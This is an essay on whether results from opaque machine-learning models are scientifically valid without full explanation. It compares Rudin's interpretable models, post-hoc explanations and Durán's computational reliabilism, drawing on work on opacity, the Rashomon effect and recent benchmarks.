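# Must AI Systems Explain Themselves Fully for Their Results to Count as Science?

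## The question and the ideas it rests on

Scientists in many fields use machine learning, in which a computer program adjusts itself to fit examples instead of following rules a person wrote. Neural networks are among the most capable of these programs. A trained network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical steps, governed by numbers called weights, of which there can be millions or billions. The outputs are often accurate, but usually nobody, including the people who built the network, can explain in terms a scientist would recognise how a given input led to a given output. Philosophers and machine learning researchers disagree about whether a result obtained this way is scientifically valid, and about what would make it so.

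Much of the disagreement is about what "valid" means. Suppose, for example, that a network has learned from laboratory records of 10,000 compounds, each marked according to whether it killed a certain bacterium. Its builders then tested it on another 1,000 compounds that they had held back. It predicted that 200 of these would kill the bacterium, and 180 did. Now it picks out a new compound. A chemist may believe that the compound will kill the bacterium. She may also believe that it does so by tearing open the cell's membrane. And she may understand why a molecule of that shape does this to a membrane, well enough to say what would happen if she swapped one group of atoms for another.

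The figure of 180 out of 200 directly supports the prediction, at least if the new compound resembles the ones in the test. It gives very little support to the claim about the membrane, because the network might have relied on a part of the molecule that is only correlated with killing in the records, perhaps because one team made most of the successful compounds from the same starting material. To support the claim about the mechanism, the chemist needs experiments on membranes. If their results support the claim, she can reasonably believe it, and so can a doctor who reads her paper but doesn't understand the chemistry. The doctor then has a well-founded belief about how the compound works without understanding why it works that way.

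The chemist could also test the compound on the bacterium in a dish. Her belief would then rest on the test result, and the network would matter only as the source of the suggestion. The dispute matters most where scientists have no such check or cannot afford one. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who were considering deep neural networks for sorting particle collisions, a prospect some of them called "a nightmare". The sorting discards all but about 100 of the 600 million collisions that the detectors register each second, so a collision discarded by mistake may leave no data to examine.

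Writers on the subject use "scientifically valid" and similar terms for all three of these things. In *Beyond transparency*, the philosopher Juan Durán (2025) openly treats believing that an output is true, that it has scientific value and that one can trust it as much the same, and he takes "true" to mean adequate for the purpose at hand. That is a standard for predictions and other outputs. Physicists who write about discovery ask for more. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) say that a genuine discovery requires both an understanding of how the model works and a link from the model to existing physics. They ask much less of a "surrogate", a network that imitates a slow simulation to save computing time. Physicists can leave its workings largely unexamined, provided that its outputs match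 the simulation's and they know the range over which this holds. Their standard doesn't contradict Durán's, because a surrogate has to deliver predictions, while a discovery is a claim about nature. Whether a result needs a full explanation may well depend on the claim it is used to support.

### Opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys brought the word "opaque" into this discussion in a 2004 book on computational science, where he wrote that simulations are opaque because "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and ...". Humphreys (2009) defined the idea more exactly in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that matter to knowing whether the result is right. It is *essentially* opaque if someone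 with that person's nature could never know them all. A long proof is opaque in the weaker sense to a student who has read half of it, until the student reads the rest. Most simulations are opaque in the stronger sense because they run through more operations than any person or group could follow.

The definition depends on the word "relevant", and Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never makes clear which elements are relevant. If one divides a simulation into large pieces, such as the state of the whole system at each moment, the pieces plainly matter, but they are few, and a scientist can inspect the result of each. If one divides it into single additions, no one can know them all, but it is doubtful that each addition matters. Either way, the simulation does not count as opaque under the definition, though Humphreys wanted it to. Durán and Nico Formanek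 had already proposed that a process is opaque to people who cannot access and survey all the steps of the justification, which in practice means that they cannot check by hand that the computation is correct. Beisbart thinks this is an improvement but still too narrow, and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise.

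Humphreys compares simulations with scientific instruments. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a user must know what happens between an instrument's input and output in order to know that its display is accurate. If the user does not need to know this, the instrument's inner workings are not relevant elements for her, and the instrument is not opaque to her under the 2009 definition. A defender of unexplained predictions can say the same about a network. The definition alone therefore cannot establish that opacity damages a result. One must first settle which steps bear on which claim. A computation is then opaque for a given claim if humans cannot survey or know the steps that bear on it.

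It also matters what kind of knowledge is missing. Creel separates three kinds of transparency that people can have or lack independently:

- *Functional* transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, in the sense of the high-level rules that take inputs to outputs.
- *Structural* transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm. Cosmologists lacked some of it until they compared two standard software packages and found coding errors that the field had not noticed.
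- *Run* transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, and no amount of reading the code would reveal it.

Given a small neural network's weights and an input, a person could trace the response of every unit and arrive at the right output. She would still not know why the network succeeds or how much each unit contributed. Under this scheme, she lacks functional transparency, which is knowledge of the rule that the calculations carry out. A printout of the calculations, which the owners of most networks could readily supply, would therefore not meet a demand to lay out a system's reasoning "in full."

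Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, review several further distinctions, including the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between opacity about *how* a network learns and opacity about *what* it has learned. The chemist wants to know what the network picked up on in the molecules, much more than how training shifted its weights. Doboszewski and Elder also note that some systems are closed to outsiders only because a company keeps them secret, a real problem that disclosure would solve. The philosophical dispute concerns systems that stay opaque even when everything is disclosed. People worry that they cannot know whether to trust the outputs of such systems and that they will not understand the physical system under study. Doboszewski and Elder regard both worries as contested.

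### The phenomenon, the model and the explanation

Notation adapted from Oh (2024), *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, distinguishes three things that discussions of "explaining the AI" often blur. The symbol f stands for the phenomenon. In the invented case, f maps each compound to its actual effect on the bacterium. Nobody has f written down. Training searches a large set of candidate functions and settles on one, the model h*, which approximates f.

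Researchers can make h* intelligible in two ways. They can restrict the candidates before training to models that people can read, such as a short list of if-then rules or a sum of a few weighted terms. The resulting model is *intrinsically interpretable* and needs no separate explanation. Alternatively, they can use training to select h* from the wide set and then construct a *post-hoc* explanation, a simpler function g* that approximates h*'s behaviour. One widely used method, LIME, takes a single prediction and fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs for similar inputs. If a medical model has predicted that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and headache counted in favour of that prediction and that the absence of fatigue counted against it.

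The three functions give three relations to check. The model is reliable to the extent that h* matches f, and test data provide evidence of this by comparing the model's outputs with outcomes. The explanation is faithful to the extent that g* matches h*. Scientists usually want to learn about f from g*, but Oh and Jin (2026) point out in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that neither check ensures they can. A model could be reliable and its explanation faithful even if the model reached its answers in a different way from how nature produces the outcomes. For example, the network that relies on a tell-tale starting material predicts well, and a faithful explanation would show that it relies on that fragment, but a chemist who concluded that the fragment kills bacteria would be wrong.

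Even a readable model, such as a short list of rules, can predict well without describing how nature works. Reading h* therefore gives *model understanding*, a grasp of how the model gets its outputs. *Phenomenon understanding*, a grasp of how the part of the world behind the data works, requires more. Oh and Jin borrow the philosopher Emily Sullivan's phrase understanding *with* a model, as opposed to understanding *of* it.

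Researchers disagree about whether scientists can have understanding with a model without having understanding of it. Sullivan (2022) argues that "model simplicity and transparency are not needed for understanding phenomena", though she acknowledges that understanding how a model works seems necessary for understanding the phenomenon it captures. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes the opposing intuition that scientists cannot transfer understanding from a model to its target if they have no understanding of the model.

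Writers in this field use terms differently, which makes their papers harder to compare. Gambhir and his co-authors reserve "interpretability" for grasping a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that structure to knowledge of the domain. They hold that the connection is impossible without at least some grasp of the structure. Other writers use the two words interchangeably.

### What justifies a belief

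The debate over opaque models has borrowed much of its structure from an older one in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. *Internalism* holds that a person's belief is justified only by something that the person can become aware of. The key idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, is access to the basis of one's belief. For example, a man believes that his bus leaves at 8:40 because he read the timetable this morning, and he can say so if asked. *Externalism* denies that such access is always necessary. Suppose the same man picks up the telephone and knows from one word that his sister is calling, though he could not say which features of the sound gave her away. An externalist can count his belief as justified because he reliably recognises her voice, whether or not he has ever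 reflected on it.

The best-known externalist theory is *process reliabilism*, introduced by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), he looked for what the ordinary sources of justified belief have in common. Seeing, remembering and reasoning carefully mostly produce true beliefs, whereas wishful thinking and guesswork often produce false ones. Goldman proposed that the reliability of the process that caused a belief determines whether the belief is justified. Good evidence that plays no part in causing the belief does not justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the example of Arthur, who justifiedly believes premises from which a conclusion follows, but believes the conclusion only because he hopes it is true. His belief in the conclusion is unjustified.

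The standard of reliability is deliberately vague. The proportion of true beliefs a process produces must be well above one half but need not reach one. That proportion can be a frequency, meaning how often the process gets things right in the actual world, or a propensity, which also covers possible cases that have never come up. The difference matters in practice for a network, because a test set measures its frequency of correct results on past examples, while a scientist about to use it on a new kind of compound needs to know its propensity.

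The standard objection comes from Laurence BonJour, who in 1980 imagined a man called Norman with a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence for or against having this power. One day it leads him to believe that the President is in New York. Simple reliabilism implies that his belief is justified. Most people feel that it is not, because as far as he can tell, it could be just a hunch. Reliabilists have several replies. One, from Goldman himself, is that people judge beliefs against a mental list of processes they have learned to approve or disapprove of, and clairvoyance resembles the ones they disapprove of.

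### How the old dispute maps onto the new one

Oh explicitly compares intrinsically interpretable models to internalism, since both require direct access to the reasoning, and post-hoc methods to externalism. Durán draws a similar contrast between two definitions of justification. On the view he rejects, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output when someone has shown the path by which the algorithm arrived at it and the person has reasons to believe that this was the path. On his own view, the person is justified if and only if the output came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. Durán thus extends Goldman's theory from processes in the believer's mind to processes in a machine.

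The parallel is helpful up to a point, but epistemologists use "internal" to mean internal to the thinker, while Durán means internal to the algorithm. The network's weights and the chemist's test results are both outside her head, but she can call the test results to mind. When she says "I believe this because 180 of the 200 compounds it picked out last time were killers", she is giving a reason she can access and state. That should satisfy an internalist, because internalism requires accessible reasons but doesn't require them to describe the steps that produced the output. Getting from internalism to a demand for full explanation takes a further premise, that only a system's own reasoning can be a good reason to believe its output. Everyday experience counts against that premise as a general rule, since people reasonably believe a thermometer that has agreed with other thermometers, even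 when they can't say how it works.

Externalism also fits the debate only loosely. A strict externalist would have to say that the chemist is justified even if she never saw the test results, as long as the network is reliable. She would then be in Norman's position, and it is hard to imagine a journal publishing her paper. Durán, though, wants researchers to establish reliability through tests, metrics and expert practices, all of which they can cite. Post-hoc explanations are similarly hard to classify. A scientist can read and quote one, which gives her a kind of access, but her grounds for trusting it lie in how well the method has performed. So hardly anyone in the debate about AI defends belief without reasons that can be stated. Participants disagree about whether those reasons may concern only the system's performance or must also concern its steps.

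The borrowed theories have two limits that matter for science. First, Goldman said he was describing ordinary standards of justification, not trying to improve them, so even if he is right, a scientific community might reasonably ask for more. Second, both theories are about belief. They apply to the chemist's prediction, and to her claim about the membrane if the experiments count as part of the process behind it, but a person can satisfy either theory without understanding anything.

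Most of the argument concerns three positions on opaque models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin holds that researchers should build models that people can understand directly, because an explanation made afterwards only approximates what the model computes. Durán holds that people are justified in believing a reliable algorithm's output even if nobody can explain how the algorithm produced it. Oh holds that scientists can still learn about nature from an approximate explanation made afterwards if they test what it suggests as a hypothesis.

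## The case for models whose reasoning can be read directly

Many people feel that they should not believe a computer's answer until they have seen how the computer reached it. Durán labels this view of justification Definition 1 and rejects it. In his wording, someone may show the path to the output "directly or indirectly". His example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers, which scientists used to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. The system can draw a graph linking drugs, genes and diseases, where a scientist can see that baricitinib inhibits a protein associated with the virus's entry into cells. For someone who accepts Definition 1, seeing this helps justify the belief that the drug is a sensible choice.

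The words "or indirectly" make the definition broad. Durán counts LIME, which fits a simple formula around a single prediction, as a way of showing the path, although the model may never have computed anything like that formula. Cynthia Rudin would not count it, because her view amounts to a stricter reading of Definition 1. On that reading, people have good reason to think a path is real only when the model is simple enough to read, because then the path they see is the computation itself.

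Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes mainly about courts, hospitals and lenders. She uses "explanation" to mean an account of the model, so her arguments apply first to whether to believe a prediction. Getting from them to a claim about nature takes further steps.

### Rudin's objections to explaining a black box

Rudin thinks the definition of "interpretable" has to vary by field. She says an interpretable model is usually restricted in form so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what experts already know. A modeller might require that predicted risk never falls as blood pressure rises, or that the model's predictions fit a physical law. For tables of meaningful measurements, the usual restriction is to keep the model short, because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once.

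Rudin's best-known objection to post-hoc explanations is that they either make the black box redundant or are partly wrong about it. If an explanation exactly matches what the black box computes, anyone could use the explanation instead. If the black box is still needed, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are. Rudin concludes that the user can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

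The dilemma is hard to avoid for an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, but the conclusion about trust is stronger than the premises support. A doctor who doubts a tenth of the explanations may still trust the predictions because she has seen the test results. An explanation can also be incomplete without being wrong. "This model does not use the patient's age" may be true, though nobody could use it to reproduce a prediction.

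Rudin's other main objection is that an explanation can match a model's outputs while relying on different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS scores. The formula depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a linear formula that fits the effect of age poorly can compensate by giving weight to race. COMPAS itself may make no use of race beyond those correlations. If so, a defendant who took the formula as an explanation would misunderstand how his score was calculated.

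This objection applies to any explanation fitted only to a model's outputs, however closely it fits them. Rudin adds that some explanations give too little information to be useful. One example is heat maps that mark the important parts of an image. She shows a photograph of a husky for which the map supporting "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map supporting "transverse flute". She gives only examples of this problem, but other researchers have since measured failure rates.

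### Errors that readers catch

Rudin came to readable models through her work, starting in 2007, with a team that was trying to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records from the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the dataset, the algorithms they tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls that complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each case and converts it into a probability. But the power company's engineers could read the logistic regression models. Their comments led the team to correct the data and redefine the problem, which improved accuracy.

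This is a good argument for looking inside a model during research, but a weaker one against post-hoc methods, because nobody repeated the project with a black box and an explanation tool to see whether the engineers would have caught the same errors. Rudin comes close to conceding the point when discussing another case, in which a neural network for reading chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable", printed on images from one kind of machine. Rudin says that such a problem could not have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model".

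Short models also leave less room for data-entry errors, an advantage that has little to do with explanation. COMPAS requires more than 130 entries per person. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of people will have at least one error in their record. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to weigh separately. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know about this omission, which they could see at once in a model printed on a card.

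### Whether readable models predict worse

Few scientists would give up much accuracy for these benefits, and many believe they would have to. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, at least for data made up of meaningful measurements. She reproduces a chart from a 2016 funding call by DARPA, the American military research agency, on which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain, but the chart has no units and no data behind it. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, go further, saying that one can "pretty much always" find an accurate model that is also interpretable.

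Her most striking example is a replacement for COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, and produced this model:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
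- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises the share of mistakes plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS can rule out most of them without trying them, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. On those data, that list's true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

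The comparison is damaging to COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about neural networks than it seems. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is opaque because it is secret. Rudin notes that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The Florida result shows that a secret formula with 130 inputs was no better than three rules. A fair test of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability would compare an interpretable model with the strongest available black box.

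Credit scoring comes closer to that. In 2018 the scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. One team, which included Rudin, submitted an additive model instead. Such a model gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results, so a reader can see how risk changes with, say, income. According to Rudin, interpretable models and explained black boxes performed equally well on these data, and the additive model won one of the competition's prizes. Bruce Hoadley, who designed scores at FICO, had already reported in 2001 that his additive scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights.

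Older surveys also support this view. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a well-known collection of datasets. Whether that is good enough depends on how much the remaining predictive power matters.

### Why a simple model may exist

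Rudin has a theoretical reason to expect such results. It starts from the *Rashomon effect*, which the statistician Leo Breiman named in 2001 after a film by Akira Kurosawa in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) traces the term's history. Breiman had noticed that for many datasets there is a large number of different models with about the same error rate. Rudin calls the collection of all models whose accuracy is close to the best the *Rashomon set*. If the set is large and varied, she argues, it probably includes a model that people can read. In her 2025 essay she sets out how this comes about:

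1. Outcomes are partly a matter of chance. Two borrowers may have identical records, and one repays while the other defaults, so no model that sees only the records can be right about both.
2. Chance makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample. A model that fits its training data closely then does worse on new data, because some of what it fitted was luck.
3. Analysts see the poor test results and respond by choosing from a simpler family of models.
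4. Within that family, a larger fraction of the models perform about equally well.
5. Simple functions can approximate complicated ones. Imagine a good model in the form of a curve with many small wiggles. Many similar curves predict nearly as well, and if there are enough of them, some will be smoother and need fewer terms to write down.

Under this argument, an accurate, readable model is likely but not guaranteed. The argument requires enough noise and a simple family of models that can come close to the complicated one. It also provides no method for finding the model. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train.

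Rudin states the main limit of her claim. The Rashomon effect may be much weaker in "non-noisy" problems, where the input determines the answer, as a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. She acknowledges that extremely complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language. On noisy problems, she says, such networks have not noticeably improved results, "because they can't". Her claim therefore does not cover a good deal of current science, such as detecting galaxies in telescope images, which is more like recognizing a chair than judging a borrower.

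### The newest evidence on tables of data

The claim that neural networks cannot make progress on noisy problems now looks too strong. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults, which are noisy in Rudin's sense. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Random guessing scores 0.5. TabPFN-3, a neural network trained in advance on a vast number of tables, many of them artificial, performed best. Given a table of past loans, it predicts the outcomes of new ones without further training. It averaged 0.764, against 0.750 for the best conventional method, CatBoost, which adds up the predictions of many decision trees.

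Baesens and colleagues also varied the data to see where each method struggled. Logistic regression was the readable model in these trials:

| Condition | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 loans | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| 15% of borrowers default | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| 0.25% of borrowers default | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

Logistic regression, the readable model, has a lower AUC than TabPFN-3 in every row, by 0.027 to 0.067. It is level with CatBoost when data are scarce and slightly ahead when defaults are very rare. In a statistical test across the full datasets, TabPFN-3 ranked above the rest, but logistic regression and CatBoost did not differ significantly. Logistic regression also did better at matching the overall default rate, which AUC does not measure. Its average predicted rate was within 0.08 percentage points of the true rate, averaged over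 the datasets, while TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 points on average.

The network's gain here could be consistent with the Rashomon argument if that argument concerns an analyst who has a single dataset to learn from. Models that tie on a small, noisy sample need not tie on new cases, and a network that has already seen many other tables may be better at choosing among them. That would fit the finding that TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost shrank from 0.023 with 750 loans to 0.009 with 30,000. However, Baesens and colleagues say their benchmark does not show why these networks do well. A readable model as good as TabPFN-3 might still exist for each dataset, but an analyst with only that dataset might have no way to identify it.

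The benchmark is also a poor test of Rudin's recommendation. She regards plain linear models as too simple for most problems and prefers additive models and optimised decision trees, neither of which Baesens and colleagues included. There is some indirect evidence on how such models compare with opaque ones. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that the explainable boosting machine, a modern additive model, is competitive on several standard datasets with XGBoost, another method that combines many trees. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that TabPFN, a type of pretrained network, averaged 0.854 over 49 datasets, against 0.828 for XGBoost. If both results hold more widely, the best readable models trail the best opaque ones on ordinary tables by a few hundredths. A scientist looking for a hypothesis probably would not notice that margin,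 though it might be worth a lot of money to a bank.

Rudin's policy proposals can still hold despite a gap of this size. She suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. She accepts that some applications may need a black box, though she had not come across such a case. Scientific journals could adopt the weaker rule now, and readers would then know whether a paper's black box had added any accuracy.

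### Networks built to be readable

Short lists of rules do not work for images and text, so some researchers have tried to make the networks themselves readable. Rudin describes one that identifies birds. During training, it selects parts of the photographs as prototypes, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It then identifies the species in a new photograph by finding parts that resemble the prototypes and adding up the similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on. The explanation is faithful because the network actually uses this sum to decide. But the network also learned what counts as similar, so a reader can see that it matched two throats without knowing whether colour, texture or lighting made them match.

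In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with language. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Like other language models, it turns a text into a long list of numbers before choosing a word. It then rewrites that list as a sum of three parts: named concepts from a library of more than 33,000, unnamed concepts, and a remainder. The score for each possible word is exactly the sum of their contributions. Users can see which concepts raised a word's score, and can turn a concept up or down to change the output.

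The loss in performance is moderate. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size scored between 48.2 and 67.3, with a mean of 57.8, but their developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing power to train them. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found that the layer reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale. This is evidence against the belief that large models would lose too much performance if they were made readable, although eight billion parameters is still small for a language model.

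A person can read only part of Steerling-8B's reasoning. The concept layer accounts for about 88% of the size of the contributions to a word's score, but this figure includes the concepts without names. Up to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can contribute to a single word, far more than the seven or so items that Rudin thinks people can handle. The layer also comes at the end of the network, after the ordinary, opaque part has determined which concepts are present in a text. By Rudin's standard, the sum of contributions faithfully explains the model's last step but leaves most of the earlier ones unexplained.

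Readable models have had more success when scientists want an equation, as they often do. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, Saveliev, Holt and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose terms for an equation, fitted the equation to data, and kept the six terms that reduced the error most. They repeated this many times and compared the resulting equations with neural networks and XGBoost on six biological and medical datasets. On real data about how fast patients clear the drug warfarin, the equation had a slightly lower error than the best opaque model (0.565 against 0.593), a difference well within the margin of error. The equations did far better than the opaque models on two lung cancer simulations, but known equations had generated those data, which favours a method that looks for equations. On measurements of RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, the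 equation's error was about 50% higher than that of the best network.

The RNA polymerase data nevertheless produced the most interesting result. The enzyme pauses as it moves along a gene, and the team ran their method again to predict how strong the pauses are. In the new equation, the terms for DNA methylation, a chemical marking on the DNA, had an overall negative effect, which suggested that methylation suppresses pausing. When the team treated human cancer cells with a drug that removes the marking, pauses became more frequent and stronger. A biologist could go directly from the equation to the experiment because she can read the sign of a coefficient.

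### What reading a model can justify

The experiment, not the equation, confirmed the claim about methylation. Saveliev and colleagues themselves call the equation an "interpretable approximation" that generates hypotheses. Their method found the methylation effect in seven of ten runs on the original data, so a scientist who ran it once might have got an equation without that effect.

This is a general problem for readable models, and the Rashomon effect makes it worse. When many models perform well, there is likely to be a simple one among them, but there are likely to be several. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that equally accurate additive models can differ substantially. One may use a few variables with complicated curves, and another may use more variables with simpler curves. Breiman used the effect to criticize statisticians who read their models as descriptions of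 the world. Two of them could fit different models to the same data, both perfectly readable and both passing the standard checks, and reach "different pictures of nature's mechanism", at most one of which could be right.

Ma, Liang and Li (2026), in *Behavior Learning (BL)*, take this to be a serious defect of most interpretable models, which they say cannot support reliable estimates of the true quantities. They propose a network made of blocks that each describe someone maximising a benefit within limits, and they prove that under certain conditions one version of it has a unique interpretation. This uniqueness is valuable, but it holds only within the family of models they chose. If house buyers do not maximise anything, the network will still return a single, clear description of what they supposedly maximise. Every readable model simplifies the world in some such way, and reading the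 model does not correct the simplification.

Rudin accepts much of this. She says a model that predicts new crimes from old ones can be perfectly interpretable even though the old crimes do not cause the new ones. To find causes, she prefers methods that do not depend on reading any one model. One measures how important a variable is across many good models fitted to many resamplings of the data. Another compares cases almost identical except for the factor in question. So the leading defender of readable models does not think that reading a model is either necessary or sufficient to justify a claim about nature.

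Durán argues that seeing inside an algorithm is not enough to justify even a prediction. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, and it scored about 95%. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, the score fell to about 48%, which suggested that the original network had found a real pattern. Durán objects that nobody is justified in believing that a man is a criminal because of the shape of his mouth. He says that pointing to the functions inside the network would not help, because those functions produced the output and cannot also justify it.

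Durán is right that visible reasoning can be bad reasoning. But Wu and Zhang's study is an odd example to use against transparency, because they relied on their network's score, which is evidence of performance. A readable version of the network would have helped their critics, because it would have listed features such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth, and any reader could have objected that these do not make someone a criminal. Durán grants in a footnote that a defender of explanations could argue this way. The objection would still depend on what the reader already knew about crime. A biologist reading an equation about a poorly understood enzyme has much less knowledge to draw on, and she may have to run the experiment before she can say whether the reasoning makes sense.

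## The case that reliability justifies belief without explanation

Durán's *computational reliabilism* holds that reliability can justify belief without an explanation. It began as a view about simulations, such as programs that calculate how an epidemic would spread. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, point out that nobody can check every step of a large simulation. If justification required such a check, scientists could not justifiably believe most simulation results. They propose that scientists may believe a result if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. In an example they borrow from Goldman, a good cup of espresso from an unreliable machine is luck and gives no reason to expect another, but a good cup from a reliable machine makes another likely if the machine is still in the kitchen.

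Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The first is verification, which checks that the program correctly solves the equations behind it, together with validation, which compares its results with measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models agree. They give the example of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that followed individual people and one that followed whole populations linked by travel. The third is the past successes and failures of similar methods, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own.

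Durán and Formanek depart from Goldman on one important point. Goldman holds that a reliable process justifies a belief whether or not anyone has shown that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think this leaves it unclear why scientists put so much work into verification and validation, so they require a researcher who relies on such a check to have reasons for thinking the check itself is reliable. Those reasons may depend on other methods, which need reasons too, and they admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

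Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the view to medicine. They imagine a program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses, and say that medical staff are justified in believing a dose is right because a program that is mostly right produced it. Whether to act on that belief is a separate question. If an algorithm reliably warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, two doctors may both be justified in believing the warning, yet one may give antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

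Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot be the basis of trust. The usual way to explain a black box is to run a second program on it, but users generally can't see inside that program either, and it might have ignored a variable that mattered. To trust it, they would need an explanation of the second program, and so on. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that only an explanation can justify trust. It doesn't affect Rudin's readable models, which need no second program, and researchers can still test an explanation tool just as they would test a diagnostic one. Durán and Jongsma count transparency as one sign of reliability among others. At one point they call it necessary, although their summary says that computational reliabilism does not require it.

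### Definition 2

The current version of the theory is in the chapter that Durán published in final form in 2026. His Definition 2 has three parts:

- A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it.
- A reliable algorithmic system is one whose outputs are true most of the time.
- To achieve this, people must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained the algorithm in accordance with a range of *reliability indicators*.

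The word "system" matters, because Durán means to include the people and practices around the program as well as the code.

He also reads "most of the time" as a propensity, not merely a track record. Following the philosopher William Alston, he counts a method as reliable if it would usually give good results across an "appropriate range of cases". Durán doesn't argue for this at length, but simple examples support it. If someone happens to check a stopped clock only at the time it shows, the clock has a perfect record, but nobody should rely on it. A new instrument may be well made even though it has no record yet. Scientists can't observe a propensity directly, and a test score is good evidence of it only if the test cases resemble the later ones. Durán's indicators are supposed to supply the rest of the evidence.

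He sorts the indicators into three types. *Technical performance* covers testing, data handling and program design. For example, developers can compare an algorithm's prediction of how a disease will progress with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of it. Indicators can also reveal that a system is unreliable. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses, had not tested its software thoroughly. Its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent an overdose if the software failed. An inspector could have noticed these faults without following the machine's calculations.

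*Computer-based scientific practice* is about how well the system incorporates scientific concepts, theories and expertise. A program that classifies people as healthy or unhealthy needs a definition of health. Programmers can easily code one based on normal ranges for bodily measurements, but Durán points out that some communities consider anyone who has had a blood transfusion unhealthy. The program applies its coded definition to everybody in the database, and knowing whether that is appropriate takes expertise.

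Durán calls the last type the *social construction of reliability*, by which he mostly means ordinary scientific criticism: attempts to replicate a result, checks that it fits what is already known, and arguments about which errors are tolerable. His main example is the debate that followed the proposal to treat COVID-19 with baricitinib.

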